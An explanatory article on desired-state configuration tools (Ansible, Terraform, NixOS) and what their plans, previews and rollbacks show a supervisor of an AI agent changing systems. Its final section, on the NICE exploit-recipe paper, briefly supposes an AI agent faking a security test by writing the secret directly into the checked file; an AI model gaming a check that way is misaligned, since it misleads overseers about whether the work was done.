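# Desired-state configuration as a specification of what an AI agent should change

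## Asking for a result instead of a list of steps

Desired-state configuration is a way of managing computers in which a person writes down what should be true of a system and a tool works out what to change. Administrators use it for single machines, fleets of servers and whole cloud accounts, with tools such as Ansible, Terraform and Kubernetes. The older way is to write out the steps, such as installing a package, editing a file and restarting a service. The choice has become pressing again because language models now change systems too. A model that works at a command line produces steps, while the person who gave it the job wanted a result.

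Suppose someone wants the environment variable LC_ALL to have the value "C" on the whole system. An environment variable is a named value that a program inherits when it starts. LC_ALL governs language and regional conventions, such as the order in which a program sorts text, and "C" selects a plain default. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests programs written by language models on 21 tasks, including this one. According to the paper, the common solution is to put the variable in `/etc/environment`, a file with one KEY=VALUE pair on each line.

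### The same request as a command and as a description

An administrator can add the line with one shell command:

```
echo 'LC_ALL=C' >> /etc/environment
```

The double arrow means "append to the end of the file". On most machines the command works the first time, but each later run adds another identical line.

The duplicate LC_ALL lines are untidy but harmless. When someone logs in, Kinchlea's *pam_env module* (1997) reads this file and sets each variable in order. A new value overwrites any existing value, according to the manual page *PAM_PUTENV(3)* from Linux-PAM, the set of modules that handles logins on Linux. So the last LC_ALL line takes effect, and here all the LC_ALL lines are the same.

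The command can do more damage if the file starts out differently. Suppose the last line is `LANG=en_US.UTF-8` with no line break after it. The command then produces `LANG=en_US.UTF-8LC_ALL=C`, which gives LANG an invalid value and leaves LC_ALL without one. Running the command again sets LC_ALL on its own line but doesn't repair LANG.

In Ansible, a tool that connects to machines over the network and carries out tasks on them, the same request can look like this:

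```
- name: LC_ALL is C for the whole system
  ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
    path: /etc/environment
    line: LC_ALL=C
    state: present
```

The task specifies a file, a line and the condition "present", with no instruction to append. The steps are in the module, `lineinfile`, which is ready-made code for this kind of change. Ansible's *lineinfile.py* shows that the module reads the file and compares each line with `LC_ALL=C`. If it finds the line, it writes nothing and reports no change. Otherwise, it adds the line at the end, first adding a line break if the file doesn't end with one. A second run therefore leaves the file unchanged, and LANG stays in the file. If the file does not exist, the module stops with an error unless the task also contains `create: yes`, whereas the shell command would create the file without warning.

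In one case, though, the shell command works better than the description. Suppose a colleague later adds `LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8` below the existing line, so new sessions get that value. Running the shell command again appends another `LC_ALL=C`, which takes effect because it comes last, and the user gets what they asked for. Running the Ansible task again changes nothing, because the task only checks that the line `LC_ALL=C` is present, so the variable keeps the colleague's value.

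The remedy is one more line in the task, `regexp: '^LC_ALL='`, which matches any line beginning with `LC_ALL=`. The module then replaces the last matching line, or adds a new one if none matches. That happens to suit a file in which the last line takes effect. But the pattern misses lines that begin with "export", which Kinchlea's code also accepts, so an `export LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8` lower down would still override the line the module sets.

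### Terms and a notation

The shell command is a very short *imperative script*, a list of commands to run in order. The Ansible task is a *desired-state description*, a text that states what should be true of a system after a change, without listing the steps. Ansible's own example of the declarative style is the request "put me in California." The route depends on where the traveller is, and someone already in California need not move. A running system's *live state* is what is actually true of it at a given moment. With the colleague's extra line, the live state matched the description, but the user was still disappointed.

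A description of this kind is also a *positive specification*, meaning a condition that a change must bring about rather than a list of effects it must avoid. A rule such as "never delete a user account" is a useful restriction, but an agent can comply with it by doing nothing. Doing nothing satisfies "LC_ALL is C" only if that was already true. However, a positive specification does not rule out harmful side effects. If the shell command used `>` instead of `>>`, it would erase every other variable in the file, and the condition on LC_ALL would still hold.

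Computer scientists have a compact notation for all this, which goes back to work by Tony Hoare in 1969:

{P} c {Q}

It means that if the precondition P is true before the command c runs, and c finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For the shell command, P might be "the file is writable and ends with a line break", c is the `echo` line, and Q is "the last LC_ALL line in the file is `LC_ALL=C`". If P leaves out the line break, the statement is false, as the damaged LANG line shows.

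An imperative script supplies the commands, c. The reader has to work out the intended result, Q, and usually the precondition, P, as well, since scripts seldom document the starting state they require. A desired-state description supplies Q and leaves c to the tool, which can inspect the machine and then add a line, replace a line or do nothing, depending on what it finds. The aim is for P to be very weak, so that the same text works on a fresh machine, on a half-configured one and on one where it has already run. Two properties define this aim precisely. They are idempotence (a second run has no further effect) and convergence (every permitted starting point leads to the described state).

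### Where the tools came from

Mark Burgess wrote CFEngine, the earliest of the well-known tools of this kind, in 1993, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in Oslo looking after a theoretical physics department's Unix workstations. His scripts were taking up too much time because they had to handle each variety of Unix separately, with a growing number of exceptions. In CFEngine's language, an administrator describes the final configuration, and the program runs repeatedly, moving each machine back towards it. Burgess did not promise that machines would always match the description, because they keep changing. How close they stay to it depends on how often the program runs compared with how often something disturbs them.

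Puppet appeared in 2005 and Chef in 2009, both mainly for configuring individual machines. Ansible followed in 2012. The blogger nelhage credits Puppet with largely pioneering the approach, which is fair if it means making the approach popular, but CFEngine came twelve years earlier. Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, extended the description from one machine to an entire cloud account, with its servers, networks and storage. Kubernetes runs applications in containers (packages that hold a program and what it needs) across many machines. Its users submit descriptions as plain data, and programs called controllers update the system to match.

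These tools differ a good deal, but nelhage finds the same three layers in each. The schema defines the kinds of thing the tool can manage and their properties; in Puppet, those kinds include files and mounted disks. The syntax is how the user describes particular files or servers. The convergence engine compares that description with the system and makes the changes. In the LC_ALL example, the options that `lineinfile` accepts are part of the schema, the five lines of text are the syntax, and the module's code acts as the engine.

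In practice, a tool can mix describing a result with commanding steps. An Ansible playbook, for example, is a file listing tasks that the tool carries out in order, so it is partly a script. Most modules check whether the final state already holds and stop if it does, but Ansible's *Intro to playbooks* warns that not all modules and not all playbooks behave this way, and recommends testing doubtful ones in a sandbox. Some modules run any shell command the user writes, so a playbook could include the `echo` line above and add a duplicate each time it runs.

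### Why the question arises for agents

An *agent* is a language model that acts on a computer system through tools, often a command shell, because that one tool gives access to nearly everything on the machine. An agent that works through the shell leaves behind a series of commands. The request roughly described the desired result in ordinary language, but a supervisor who looks at the commands has to work out which condition each was meant to bring about and what it assumed. Administrators have always had this trouble with one another's scripts, but they could read shell and ask the colleague who wrote them, which an agent's supervisor may not be able to do.

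Councilman and colleagues observe that agents increasingly write code for users with little or no programming expertise, who cannot spot mistakes in it. An agent may also repeat a command after a timeout or an unclear error message without knowing how far the first attempt got, so what a second run does to the file is an ordinary practical concern.

A model asked for a description may still include shell commands. Councilman and colleagues had six models write Ansible playbooks for 21 tasks, with ten attempts per model and task, and explicitly told them not to use shell commands. Of the 1,260 programs, 130 contained them anyway. The researchers had built an automatic playbook checker, which rejected all 130, including some that worked, because it lacked a specification of what the shell commands do. Adding one would require specifying the behaviour of each program that a shell can call.

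On the LC_ALL task, 27 of the 60 attempts passed the tests on all three versions of Linux the researchers tried. The models were GPT-4 and five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, so these rates don't show how well an agent would do in late 2026. But the checker would have the same difficulty with shell commands whichever model or person wrote them.

One response is to have agents describe the desired state and leave the commands to a tool. Whether that helps depends on the answers to three questions, which apply to any requested change to a running system.

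The description may not match what the user asked for. The user spoke of the whole system, but the Ansible task covers only one line in one file, and programs do not read that file when they start. According to the Linux-PAM manual page *PAM_ENV(8)*, the module that reads it runs only when an application opens a login session or sets a user's credentials. A background service that starts without either step never receives the value. This is fine for someone who cares about interactive logins but a failure for someone who wants a service to sort its output consistently, and both might well word their requests the same way. Councilman and colleagues argue that no tool can settle this, because only the user knows the intent. The best available check is to show the user a precise statement in language they can read. Their version for this task is close to plain English: `set environment variable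 LC_ALL to "C"`. It omits "system-wide" from the original request, so a user who approves it has still not settled which programs should get the value.

Ansible's module can report its planned change before writing anything, so a reader can check whether the change follows from the description. For LC_ALL, a correct plan is to add one line, replace one line or do nothing. The plan can also expose a mistake in the description. Councilman and colleagues found that some of the generated programs used a pattern without the equals sign. The pattern `^LC_ALL` also matches a line for a variable called, say, LC_ALL_BACKUP, and the module would overwrite that line. A reader can easily miss the faulty pattern in the task, but is much less likely to misread a plan that lists the line to be overwritten.

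A plan can produce the described state in a way the user doesn't want. nelhage gives the example of a service that can apply new settings either by restarting, with some downtime, or online, with none. Both methods end in the same state, so a description of that state gives the tool no reason to prefer one. The choice matters for a service with live customers, though hardly for a test environment. nelhage suggests that a tool might have a separate engine for production that refuses to carry out any destructive operation.

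A tool's report of success covers only what the tool checked, which may not include whether the live system reached the described state. After the Ansible task, `/etc/environment` may be correct while every session that was already open keeps the old value, because the login module read the file when those sessions began. An administrator can also disable reading of the file by setting `readenv=0` in the Linux-PAM configuration, and then the line has no effect on new sessions either. Printing LC_ALL in an old session would reveal the stale value, and printing it in a new session would reveal the disabled option, but rereading the file would reveal neither problem.

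## How Ansible and Terraform work out and make changes

Ansible works through one task at a time, turning a statement such as "LC_ALL=C is present in this file" into an edit on the target machine. Terraform computes the full list of changes before making any. This difference affects how much a supervisor can see in advance and what state the system is in if a run fails partway through.

### One Ansible task, from file to machine

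An administrator runs the LC_ALL task again, with its `regexp` line, on a target machine whose `/etc/environment` contains `LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8`. Ansible starts on another computer, the controller, where it reads the playbook and finds the module name `lineinfile` and its arguments. It packs the module and its helper code into a zip file, wraps the zip in a small Python script and sends the script to the target over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines. It passes the arguments separately, through the script's input rather than on the command line, because they may include a password and most systems let any user read a running program's full command line.

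On the target, the module's code, which Ansible publishes, takes these steps:

1. Read the file into a list of lines.
2. Look for the pattern `^LC_ALL=` in every line and keep the position of the last match.
3. Compare the line at that position with `LC_ALL=C`. Here they differ, so put the new line into the list and set a variable called `changed` to true.
4. Because `changed` is true, write the list to a temporary file and move that file into the place of the old one.
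5. Compare the file's owner and permissions with any that the task specifies, and correct them if they differ.
6. Return the value of `changed` and a message, here "line replaced".

Ansible prints "changed" for this task. If the line had already been `LC_ALL=C`, the variable would have stayed false, the module would have skipped step 4, and Ansible would have printed "ok". Either way, Ansible removes the module from the target and moves on to the next task.

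A task can use the `validate` option to run a command that tests the temporary file before Ansible moves it into place. If the command fails, the original file stays unchanged. Ansible's example is the file that controls who may act as administrator, where a syntax error could lock everyone out.

Each module makes its own comparison, so how informative an "ok" is depends on the module's code. Some options can never produce an "ok". For example, a task in Ansible's *modules intro* sets a web server's state to "restarted". No server can already be in that state in any useful sense, so the task restarts it on every run.

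### Check mode

Adding `--check` to the command gives a preview. `lineinfile` reads and compares as before, but the write in step 4 has the condition `changed and not module.check_mode`, so nothing reaches the file. The prediction comes from the same comparison as a real run, and it is just as good provided the file doesn't change in between. With `--diff` as well, the output includes the old and new lines:

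```
-LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8
+LC_ALL=C
```

This doesn't work for a *shell step*, a raw shell command inside an otherwise declarative description. If a task runs `/opt/setup.sh`, there is no target state to compare with the machine. The only general way to find out what the script would change is to run it, which check mode has to avoid. Working out the changes by reading the script would require a specification of every program it calls. The lack of such specifications is also why the checker built by Councilman and colleagues rejects shell commands.

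Ansible's *command.py*, the module for running commands, has only "partial" support for check mode. The author can work around this by naming a file that the command creates. Ansible skips the command if the file already exists, so check mode can predict whether the command would run, but not what it would do. Modules with no support for check mode do nothing and report nothing, so a list of predicted changes may be short only because many tasks were left out of it.

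Even correctly written modules can give a wrong preview when one task depends on another. Suppose the first task creates `/etc/app.conf` and the second uses `lineinfile` to edit it. In check mode the first task only reports that it would create the file, so the second can't find it and stops with an error, although a real run would succeed. Check mode also gives no output for tasks whose conditions use the results of earlier tasks. Ansible's *Validating tasks* calls check mode "just a simulation" and recommends it mainly for playbooks that configure one machine at a time.

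A playbook can also turn check mode off for a single task with `check_mode: false`. That task then runs normally even under `--check`, and can change the machine. This is useful for a harmless query whose result later tasks need. But a supervisor should search an agent's playbook for the option before previewing it, because the preview could otherwise run the command they were worried about.

### Is Ansible declarative?

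Sources disagree about whether Ansible is declarative. In *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2020) classify Ansible as procedural and Puppet as declarative, because Ansible's tasks run in written order and a different order might produce different infrastructure. Their summary table reverses the two labels, apparently by mistake. Ansible's glossary describes its resources as declarative, with the tool working out the steps.

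Both sides have a point, because one is looking at single tasks and the other at whole playbooks. The LC_ALL task is declarative, but in a playbook of such tasks the order can matter. One example from Councilman and colleagues installs the Apache web server and then starts it. If the tasks are swapped, a fresh machine has no Apache service to start when the first task runs.

The order of tasks can even decide the final state. Suppose one task sets LC_ALL to "C", and a later one, with the same pattern, sets it to "en_US.UTF-8". The file ends up with "en_US.UTF-8". On every later run, the first task changes the line and the second changes it back, so Ansible reports two changes even though the file ends up as it began. Each task describes a valid result, but the two results can't both hold. An agent that writes a playbook therefore still has to get the sequence right, and a reviewer can't just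 approve the tasks one by one.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform works through a plug-in called a provider, which translates between Terraform and a cloud company's API, the interface through which programs create and change servers, networks and so on. Here is a description for Amazon's cloud, AWS, with shortened identifiers:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
  name = "web"
  ingress {
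    protocol    = "tcp"
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  count                  = 3
  ami                    = "ami-1111"
  instance_type          = "t3.small"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
}
```

The first block specifies a security group, AWS's name for a set of firewall rules. It has one rule, which lets anyone connect on port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. The second block specifies three identical servers behind that firewall, started from the disk image `ami-1111`. Only two servers currently exist, and the rule still opens port 80, for unencrypted traffic.

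Terraform first has to match these blocks to real objects. Nothing about a server in the cloud identifies it as the first of the three, so Terraform keeps a *state file* that records which real resource corresponds to which entry in the description. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes used tags on the resources instead, but some resources, and some entire clouds, don't support tags. The file also stores each resource's dependencies, so that Terraform can delete resources in a safe order after their entries are removed from the description. Teams can keep the file in a shared location with a lock, which stops two people or two agents from running Terraform on the same resources at once.

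Terraform then runs a refresh, in which it reads the current attributes of every object in the state file through the provider and updates its records. The refresh covers only what the API exposes. If the web server program on one machine has crashed but the virtual machine is still running, Terraform will typically not detect the problem, as HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* points out.

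Terraform then compares the description with the refreshed records. The rules, as HashiCorp sets them out, are short:

- Create a resource that is in the description but has no real object in the state file.
- Destroy a resource that is in the state file but no longer in the description.
- Update a resource in place if its arguments have changed.
- Destroy and re-create it if its arguments have changed and the API can't update them in place.

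The example has four resources, because `count = 3` produces three separate entries, numbered from zero.

| Entry in the description | Object in the state file | Live state after refresh | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws_security_group.web`, port 443 | `sg-01` | port 80 | update in place |
| `aws_instance.web[0]` | `i-01` | matches | none |
| `aws_instance.web[1]` | `i-02` | matches | none |
| `aws_instance.web[2]` | none | – | create |

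The plan, reduced to its headings and last line, looks like this:

```
# aws_instance.web[2] will be created
# aws_security_group.web will be updated in-place

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The two matching servers don't appear because they need no action. The full output also lists the attributes of each change. Some of these, such as the new server's address, aren't available until the server exists.

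Under these rules, a server "exists" if the state file has a record of it. Suppose a colleague, or an agent with a shell, has already started a third server by hand. It has no entry in the state file, so Terraform doesn't check for it. Terraform still plans to create one more server, and after the apply there are four. To avoid this, someone has to import the extra server, adding it to the state file under the right name.

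On large systems, querying every object takes so long that many users turn the refresh off with `-refresh=false`. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that this option can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. Suppose someone has deleted `i-02` by hand. With the refresh, Terraform would find it missing and propose two new servers. Without the refresh, Terraform relies on its old record and proposes only one, so the user ends up with two servers after asking for three.

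### The order of the changes

Terraform determines the order of its changes from the references between the two blocks, regardless of their order in the file. The server block contains `aws_security_group.web.id`, so the servers depend on the security group, and Terraform updates the firewall rule before it creates the third server.

HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph* describes the general method. Terraform makes each resource a node and each reference an edge from a resource to the one it depends on. Users can add edges with `depends_on`. Terraform checks that the graph has no cycles, since two resources that depended on each other could never be processed. It then processes each node as soon as its dependencies are ready, up to ten at once by default.

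Terraform spares the user from putting the steps in order only where the dependency appears in the description. If the servers need a database when they start and the description doesn't mention this, Terraform may create both at the same time. Whoever writes the description still has to know about the dependency, much as someone writing an Ansible playbook does.

By default, `terraform apply` makes a new plan, shows it and waits for approval before changing anything. It can also carry out a saved plan, which may be out of date.

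### A change that forces replacement

Suppose that, before applying anything, the user also changes the disk image from `ami-1111` to `ami-2222`. AWS can't swap the image of an existing server, so the fourth rule applies to the two servers already running. The new plan is:

```
# aws_instance.web[0] must be replaced
    ~ ami = "ami-1111" -> "ami-2222" # forces replacement
# aws_instance.web[1] must be replaced
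    ~ ami = "ami-1111" -> "ami-2222" # forces replacement
# aws_instance.web[2] will be created
# aws_security_group.web will be updated in-place

Plan: 3 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

A replacement counts once under "add" and once under "destroy". The three additions are two replacements and one new server, so the number of servers only rises from two to three. One edited line in the description has turned a harmless plan into one that deletes every running server. A reader who knows what "must be replaced" means can see this in the plan, but not in the description, where the new text has the same form as the old.

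When Terraform replaces a resource, by default it destroys the old object before it creates the new one. It splits each replaced resource into two nodes in the graph, one to destroy the old object and one to create the new one. The two old servers don't depend on each other, so Terraform can destroy both at the same time, and the website may then be down until the first new server is ready.

This is the problem nelhage raised about two routes to the same end state, and Terraform gives the user some control over it. HashiCorp's *The lifecycle Meta-Argument* describes a setting, `create_before_destroy`, that makes Terraform create the replacement before destroying the old object. It isn't the default because some kinds of object need a unique name, so the old and new versions can't exist at the same time. Another setting, `prevent_destroy`, makes Terraform stop with an error instead of planning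 to destroy that resource. This comes close to the cautious production engine nelhage wanted, except that someone has to turn it on for each resource.

### When apply stops halfway

A good plan can still fail because the cloud provider may reject a request. The first plan, for example, has one addition and one change. Terraform updates the firewall rule and records the new port, then requests a third server from AWS. If AWS rejects the request because the account has reached its limit, Terraform reports the error and leaves the updated firewall rule in place.

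Once someone has raised the limit, they run the same command again. Terraform refreshes its records and finds that the rule and two servers match the description and that one server is missing. The new plan is "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". Nobody has to edit the description or work out which steps the first run completed. A shell script would need its own checks for this, or a person to read the output and decide where to restart.

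Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* (2026) is an engineer's log of a real case. The plan had shown no problems, but the apply stopped because the account it ran under lacked some permissions. The resources it had already created stayed in place. The engineer compared the output with the state file to see what existed, added the missing permissions and ran the apply again.

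Terraform does not undo a half-finished apply. Encore's *terraform apply fails*, from a company that sells a deployment platform, gives two reasons. Cloud APIs cannot create several resources as a single all-or-nothing operation, and undoing the work would mean deleting whatever the run had created, along with anything someone else had since attached to it. The second reason is a good one for a new, empty network, where the leftovers are harmless.

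Rerunning Terraform or restoring the old configuration may not fully recover from a failed replacement. Suppose the account has no permission to use `ami-2222`. Terraform can destroy both old servers before AWS rejects the new ones, leaving no servers. Running Terraform again produces a plan to add three servers, which fails for the same reason. Changing the configuration back to `ami-1111` creates three new servers, but any data that was only on the old disks is lost. With `create_before_destroy`, the creation would have failed first, and the old servers would still be running.

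Running the apply again can also fail because Terraform's record is wrong. HashiCorp's *Invalid inline policy causes aws iam role to not be tracked* describes a case in which AWS created an IAM role (a set of permissions), then rejected a faulty policy attached to it, and Terraform reported an error without recording the role. On the next run, Terraform tried to create the role again, and AWS refused because one with that name already existed. But servers in AWS can share a name, so if Terraform lost its record of a server, the next apply would create a second one and report success.

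### What Ansible's users struggle with

*The Ultimate Configuration Management Tool?* (Carreira, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) examines the trouble people have with Ansible. The researchers collected 59,157 posts from Stack Overflow, Reddit and the Ansible Forum, had a language model sort them by topic, and interviewed 20 practitioners. They checked a sample of 300 topic labels and found that about 83% were right. Their main figures cover 24,132 posts from the five years to February 2025. The topics' shares of posts overlap because one post can have several topics.

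The largest group, 44% of the posts, was about control flow, data and execution, including loops, conditions, variables and failed SSH connections. A pure description of a result would need few loops or conditions, so this fits the view that a playbook is partly a program. Carreira and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on a mixture of languages. A playbook is written in YAML, a data format, with Ansible's own keywords for conditions and loops. Inside those, the user writes expressions in Jinja2, a templating language. Loops require the usual double braces around a Jinja2 expression, but conditions omit them.

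Reliability came up in 37% of the posts, and half of the interviewees found Ansible hard to debug. One error message, which appeared in 706 posts, gives a line number with a caveat that the mistake may be elsewhere in the file. An interviewee with nine years of experience once spent eight hours on the quoting in a single line of SQL. Another moves complicated stages into a shell script to test them separately, which makes the steps visible again but gives up check mode and the automatic comparison.

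Three interviewees complained that deleting a task from an Ansible playbook doesn't undo what the task did, so they have to write another task to reverse it. Ansible has no state file, so it has no record of the deleted task. When a resource is deleted from a Terraform configuration, Terraform plans to destroy the corresponding object, which is more convenient but also more dangerous. Five interviewees wanted Ansible to roll back changes after a failure, which neither tool does.

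People post on forums when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't show whether Ansible is more or less trouble than shell scripts. The study also didn't look at agents. A language model may well have less trouble with quoting rules than people do, but it gets the same vague error messages and has to use them to decide what to try next.

Interviewees disagreed about whether Ansible should change a machine only when someone runs it. Some said this makes it harder to keep machines in the described state. One experienced interviewee had seen a problem with the alternative at a workplace that used Puppet, which runs continuously on each machine. An alert at 3 a.m. woke the administrator, who fixed the fault by hand. Puppet then restored the broken configuration, which set off a second alert. The administrator fixed the fault again and corrected Puppet's configuration as well, but Puppet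 updated itself from the shared repository, and a third alert went off.

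## How Nix rebuilds a system and Kubernetes keeps correcting one

Ansible and Terraform change what already exists. Nix, a package manager that grew out of a research project Eelco Dolstra began in 2002, builds each new version of a package in a new directory and leaves the old version unchanged. NixOS, a Linux distribution, manages the whole machine this way, including its configuration files and services. Kubernetes changes what already exists, as Ansible and Terraform do, but it keeps checking and correcting it without anyone running a command.

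### Recipes and store paths

Nix builds everything from a *derivation*, a recipe that lists a build script, its environment variables and whatever the build needs, such as source code, a compiler and libraries. People write short programs in Nix's own language, and Nix evaluates them into derivations. It puts the result of each build in its own directory in the *Nix store*. Dolstra, Löh and Pierron (2010), in *NixOS*, give this example:

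```
/nix/store/8dpf3wcgkv1ixghzjhljj9xbcd9k6z9r-xmonad-0.5
```

The 32 characters before the name are a hash, a short code that Nix computes from the derivation. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, a bachelor's thesis, and nix.dev's *Complete Store Path Calculation* both set out the rule. For an ordinary package it comes down to this:

```
digest = SHA-256(derivation with its own output path left blank)
hash   = SHA-256("output:out:sha256:" + digest + ":/nix/store:" + name),
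         shortened to 160 bits
path   = "/nix/store/" + hash + "-" + name
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits, and nobody can realistically find two texts with the same result. The output path must start blank because it will contain the hash.

A derivation refers to its dependencies by their store paths. Changing the C library therefore changes the path of every program that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Nix can compute a path before building anything, so it first checks a server called a binary cache for a prebuilt copy and compiles the program only if there is none.

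The hash is useful only if the derivation lists everything that affects the build. Nix therefore runs builds in a sandbox that hides files the derivation doesn't list and clears the environment variables. It sets HOME to `/homeless-shelter`, a directory that doesn't exist, so a build that looks for a user's personal settings finds nothing.

### Enabling an SSH server

Suppose the administrator of a NixOS machine wants to log in to it remotely. They add one line to `/etc/nixos/configuration.nix` and run `nixos-rebuild switch`:

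```
services.openssh.enable = true;
```

The option belongs to a NixOS module, a piece of Nix code that covers one part of the system. From the line, this module generates a configuration file for the SSH server and a service definition, creates an account named `sshd`, and opens port 22 in the firewall. An administrator who wants the port closed has to set `openFirewall = false`, and a reviewer who reads only that line won't see that it opens a port.

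Nix then builds whatever the store lacks, though it probably downloads OpenSSH itself from the binary cache. The service definition is a new file, so the collection of files for `/etc` gets a new store path, and so does the complete system that includes it. The kernel and everything else that doesn't depend on the change keep their old paths, and Nix reuses them.

Each complete system that Nix builds and keeps in this way is a *generation*. If the machine was on generation 41, Nix adds a symbolic link for generation 42 and redirects the link named `system`. With shortened paths:

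```
before:  system -> system-41 -> /nix/store/k2c1...-system
after:   system -> system-42 -> /nix/store/n38v...-system
```

The running services have not changed yet. NixOS's *What happens during a system switch?* describes the remaining steps. The switch updates the boot menu and identifies which services differ between the running system and the new one. It stops the services that have to stop and runs an activation script, which creates accounts and links files into `/etc`. Then it reloads or restarts changed services, starts new ones, including the SSH server, and prints the names of any that failed.

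`nixos-rebuild dry-activate` builds the new system and shows what activating it would change, as NixOS Wiki's *Nixos rebuild* explains. The preview lists services rather than lines in files, so it can show that the firewall will reload without showing that port 22 will open.

Zwinger calls a NixOS upgrade atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all, because it only moves a link. That is right for the next boot, since after a power cut the machine starts either all of generation 41 or all of generation 42. Dolstra and colleagues are more careful about a running machine, where an old database server may briefly work alongside a new web server.

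NixOS also doesn't need the removal tasks that Ansible's users complained about. If the administrator deletes the line and switches again, Nix builds a system without an SSH server. A colleague also can't quietly append a line to a file that Nix generated, because the file in `/etc` links to a read-only file in the store. Zwinger calls this approach congruent, as opposed to convergent, because it replaces the configuration instead of adjusting it towards the description.

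### What rollback does not restore

`nixos-rebuild --rollback switch` points the link back to generation 41 and activates it. The SSH server stops and port 22 closes. If generation 42 doesn't boot, the user can pick 41 from the boot menu. Nix doesn't have to reverse any edits, because generation 41 is still in the store. It stays there until someone deletes old generations and runs the garbage collector, which removes whatever the remaining generations don't use.

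Rollback covers only what Nix built. Dolstra and Hemel, in *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, put nearly everything under `/var`, where running programs keep their data, outside the scope of their approach. If a new version of a web application converts its database to a new format when it first starts, rollback brings back the old application but leaves the database in the new format, which the old application may be unable to read. Rollback also doesn't restore any rows the new version deleted. In the SSH example, the keys the server generated on its first start remain on the disk, as does any file someone copied to the machine while the server was running. An agent that can roll back a configuration still needs a database backup before an upgrade.

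### How often a rebuild gives the same result

Two people who build the same derivation get the same store path, because the path depends only on the recipe, but the files inside can still differ. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, measured how often the files match bit for bit. They ran 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix packages, dated July 2017 to April 2023. They compared the results with the copies the project's own servers had built at the time.

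Between 69% and 91% of the packages in each snapshot were identical, except during a dip in June 2020, and the share rose over the years. The dip came from an update to pip, Python's package installer, which cut the share of identical Python packages to 6%. By April 2023 that share was 98%, while the share for Haskell packages had stayed at around 60%. In every snapshot, more than 99% of packages built successfully, whether or not they were identical. The researchers' automatic tests explained only a fifth of the differences. The most common cause they detected was a build date in the package's files, found in about 15% of the differing packages.

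Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's dependencies from the binary cache, so they tested packages one at a time rather than rebuilding a whole system from source. Zwinger expects full rebuilds to give similar figures, since an earlier study recreated 99.99% of build environments. This doesn't obviously follow, because that study tested whether Nix arrives at the same list of build inputs. If some of those inputs come out slightly different when rebuilt, the final package might too. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) lists this effect among the questions that still need research.

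How much the differences matter depends on the purpose. In an earlier test, Dolstra and colleagues built 485 derivations on two machines and found differences in 3.4% of the files, almost all from timestamps. None of these differences had ever caused an observable change in behaviour. An administrator who wants two servers to behave alike can probably ignore a different timestamp, but someone who wants to check that a downloaded program came from its published source can't simply compare it with their own build. Malka and Engelen's system, Lila, helps by collecting signed reports from many people's machines, each with a hash of the recipe and a hash of the resulting files. Lila had gathered more than 150,000 reports, but they all still go through one central server.

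Zwinger lists seven problems that Nix has created or failed to solve, with remedies that people have proposed or built, often outside Nix itself:

| Problem | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between users of one machine | One user downloads a tampered package, and others get it too because its path already exists | Paths based on contents, or separate stores |
| Trust in binary caches | A cache can supply a tampered program | Compare builds from several caches |
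| Mass rebuilds | A fix to a basic library gives new paths to everything that uses it | Replace the old path inside existing files |
| Slow program starts | Programs search many directories for their libraries | Keep a list of locations for each program |
| Fixed location | Programs contain full store paths and fail if someone moves the store | Rewrite the paths, or make portable bundles |
| Impure builds | The clock or kernel version affects the result | Better sandbox, shared checksums |
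| No partial rebuilds | One changed source file means rebuilding the whole package | Smaller derivations |

People who run servers will probably notice mass rebuilds most, because an urgent one-line fix can mean downloading or compiling most of the system again. Letting an agent write the configuration also risks exposing passwords, because every user of the machine can read any file in the Nix store, including generated files with passwords in them.

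### Testing a configuration in virtual machines

Since a NixOS configuration describes a complete system, Nix can also build it as a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. olafklingt and Kožar, in *Integration testing with NixOS virtual machines*, describe tests that start one or more of these machines and operate them from Python. A test of the SSH change could look like this:

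```
pkgs.testers.runNixOSTest {
  name = "ssh-reachable";
  nodes.server = { services.openssh.enable = true; };
  nodes.client = { };
  testScript = ''
    start_all()
    server.wait_for_unit("sshd.service")
    server.wait_for_open_port(22)
    client.wait_until_succeeds("nc -z server 22")
  '';
}
```

The script waits until the SSH service is running and then until port 22 accepts connections. By default, `wait_for_open_port` tries the port from inside the server, so it would succeed even if the firewall blocked every outside connection. The last line checks for that by connecting from a second machine. According to NixOS's *Writing Tests*, the test is itself a derivation, so Nix runs it the same way it builds a package, and the build fails if the test fails.

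These machines start with empty disks. A test like this can find a closed port or a service that won't start, but it would miss the failed database conversion unless its author supplied realistic data.

*NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) uses NixOS tests to show that known security flaws can be exploited. Each of its 56 recipes contains one or more machine configurations and a script that carries out the attack. The script checks the result with ready-made tests from a library of ten, such as one for whether a user has gained administrator rights. One recipe reproduces Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory. The server runs a recent NixOS, but with OpenSSL 1.0.1e from an old snapshot of Nixpkgs. A client machine sends the server a secret number. An attacker machine then sends the server a malformed request, and the test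 passes if the reply contains the secret number.

Nguyen and colleagues restrict the checks so that an author, especially an AI agent, can't invent one that is bound to succeed. Their claim that a reader need not follow the attack in detail seems too optimistic, because the script around the check can run any command, including one that writes the secret directly into the file. They also suggest running the same recipe against a patched version, which is a better safeguard because a faked attack would still appear to succeed there.

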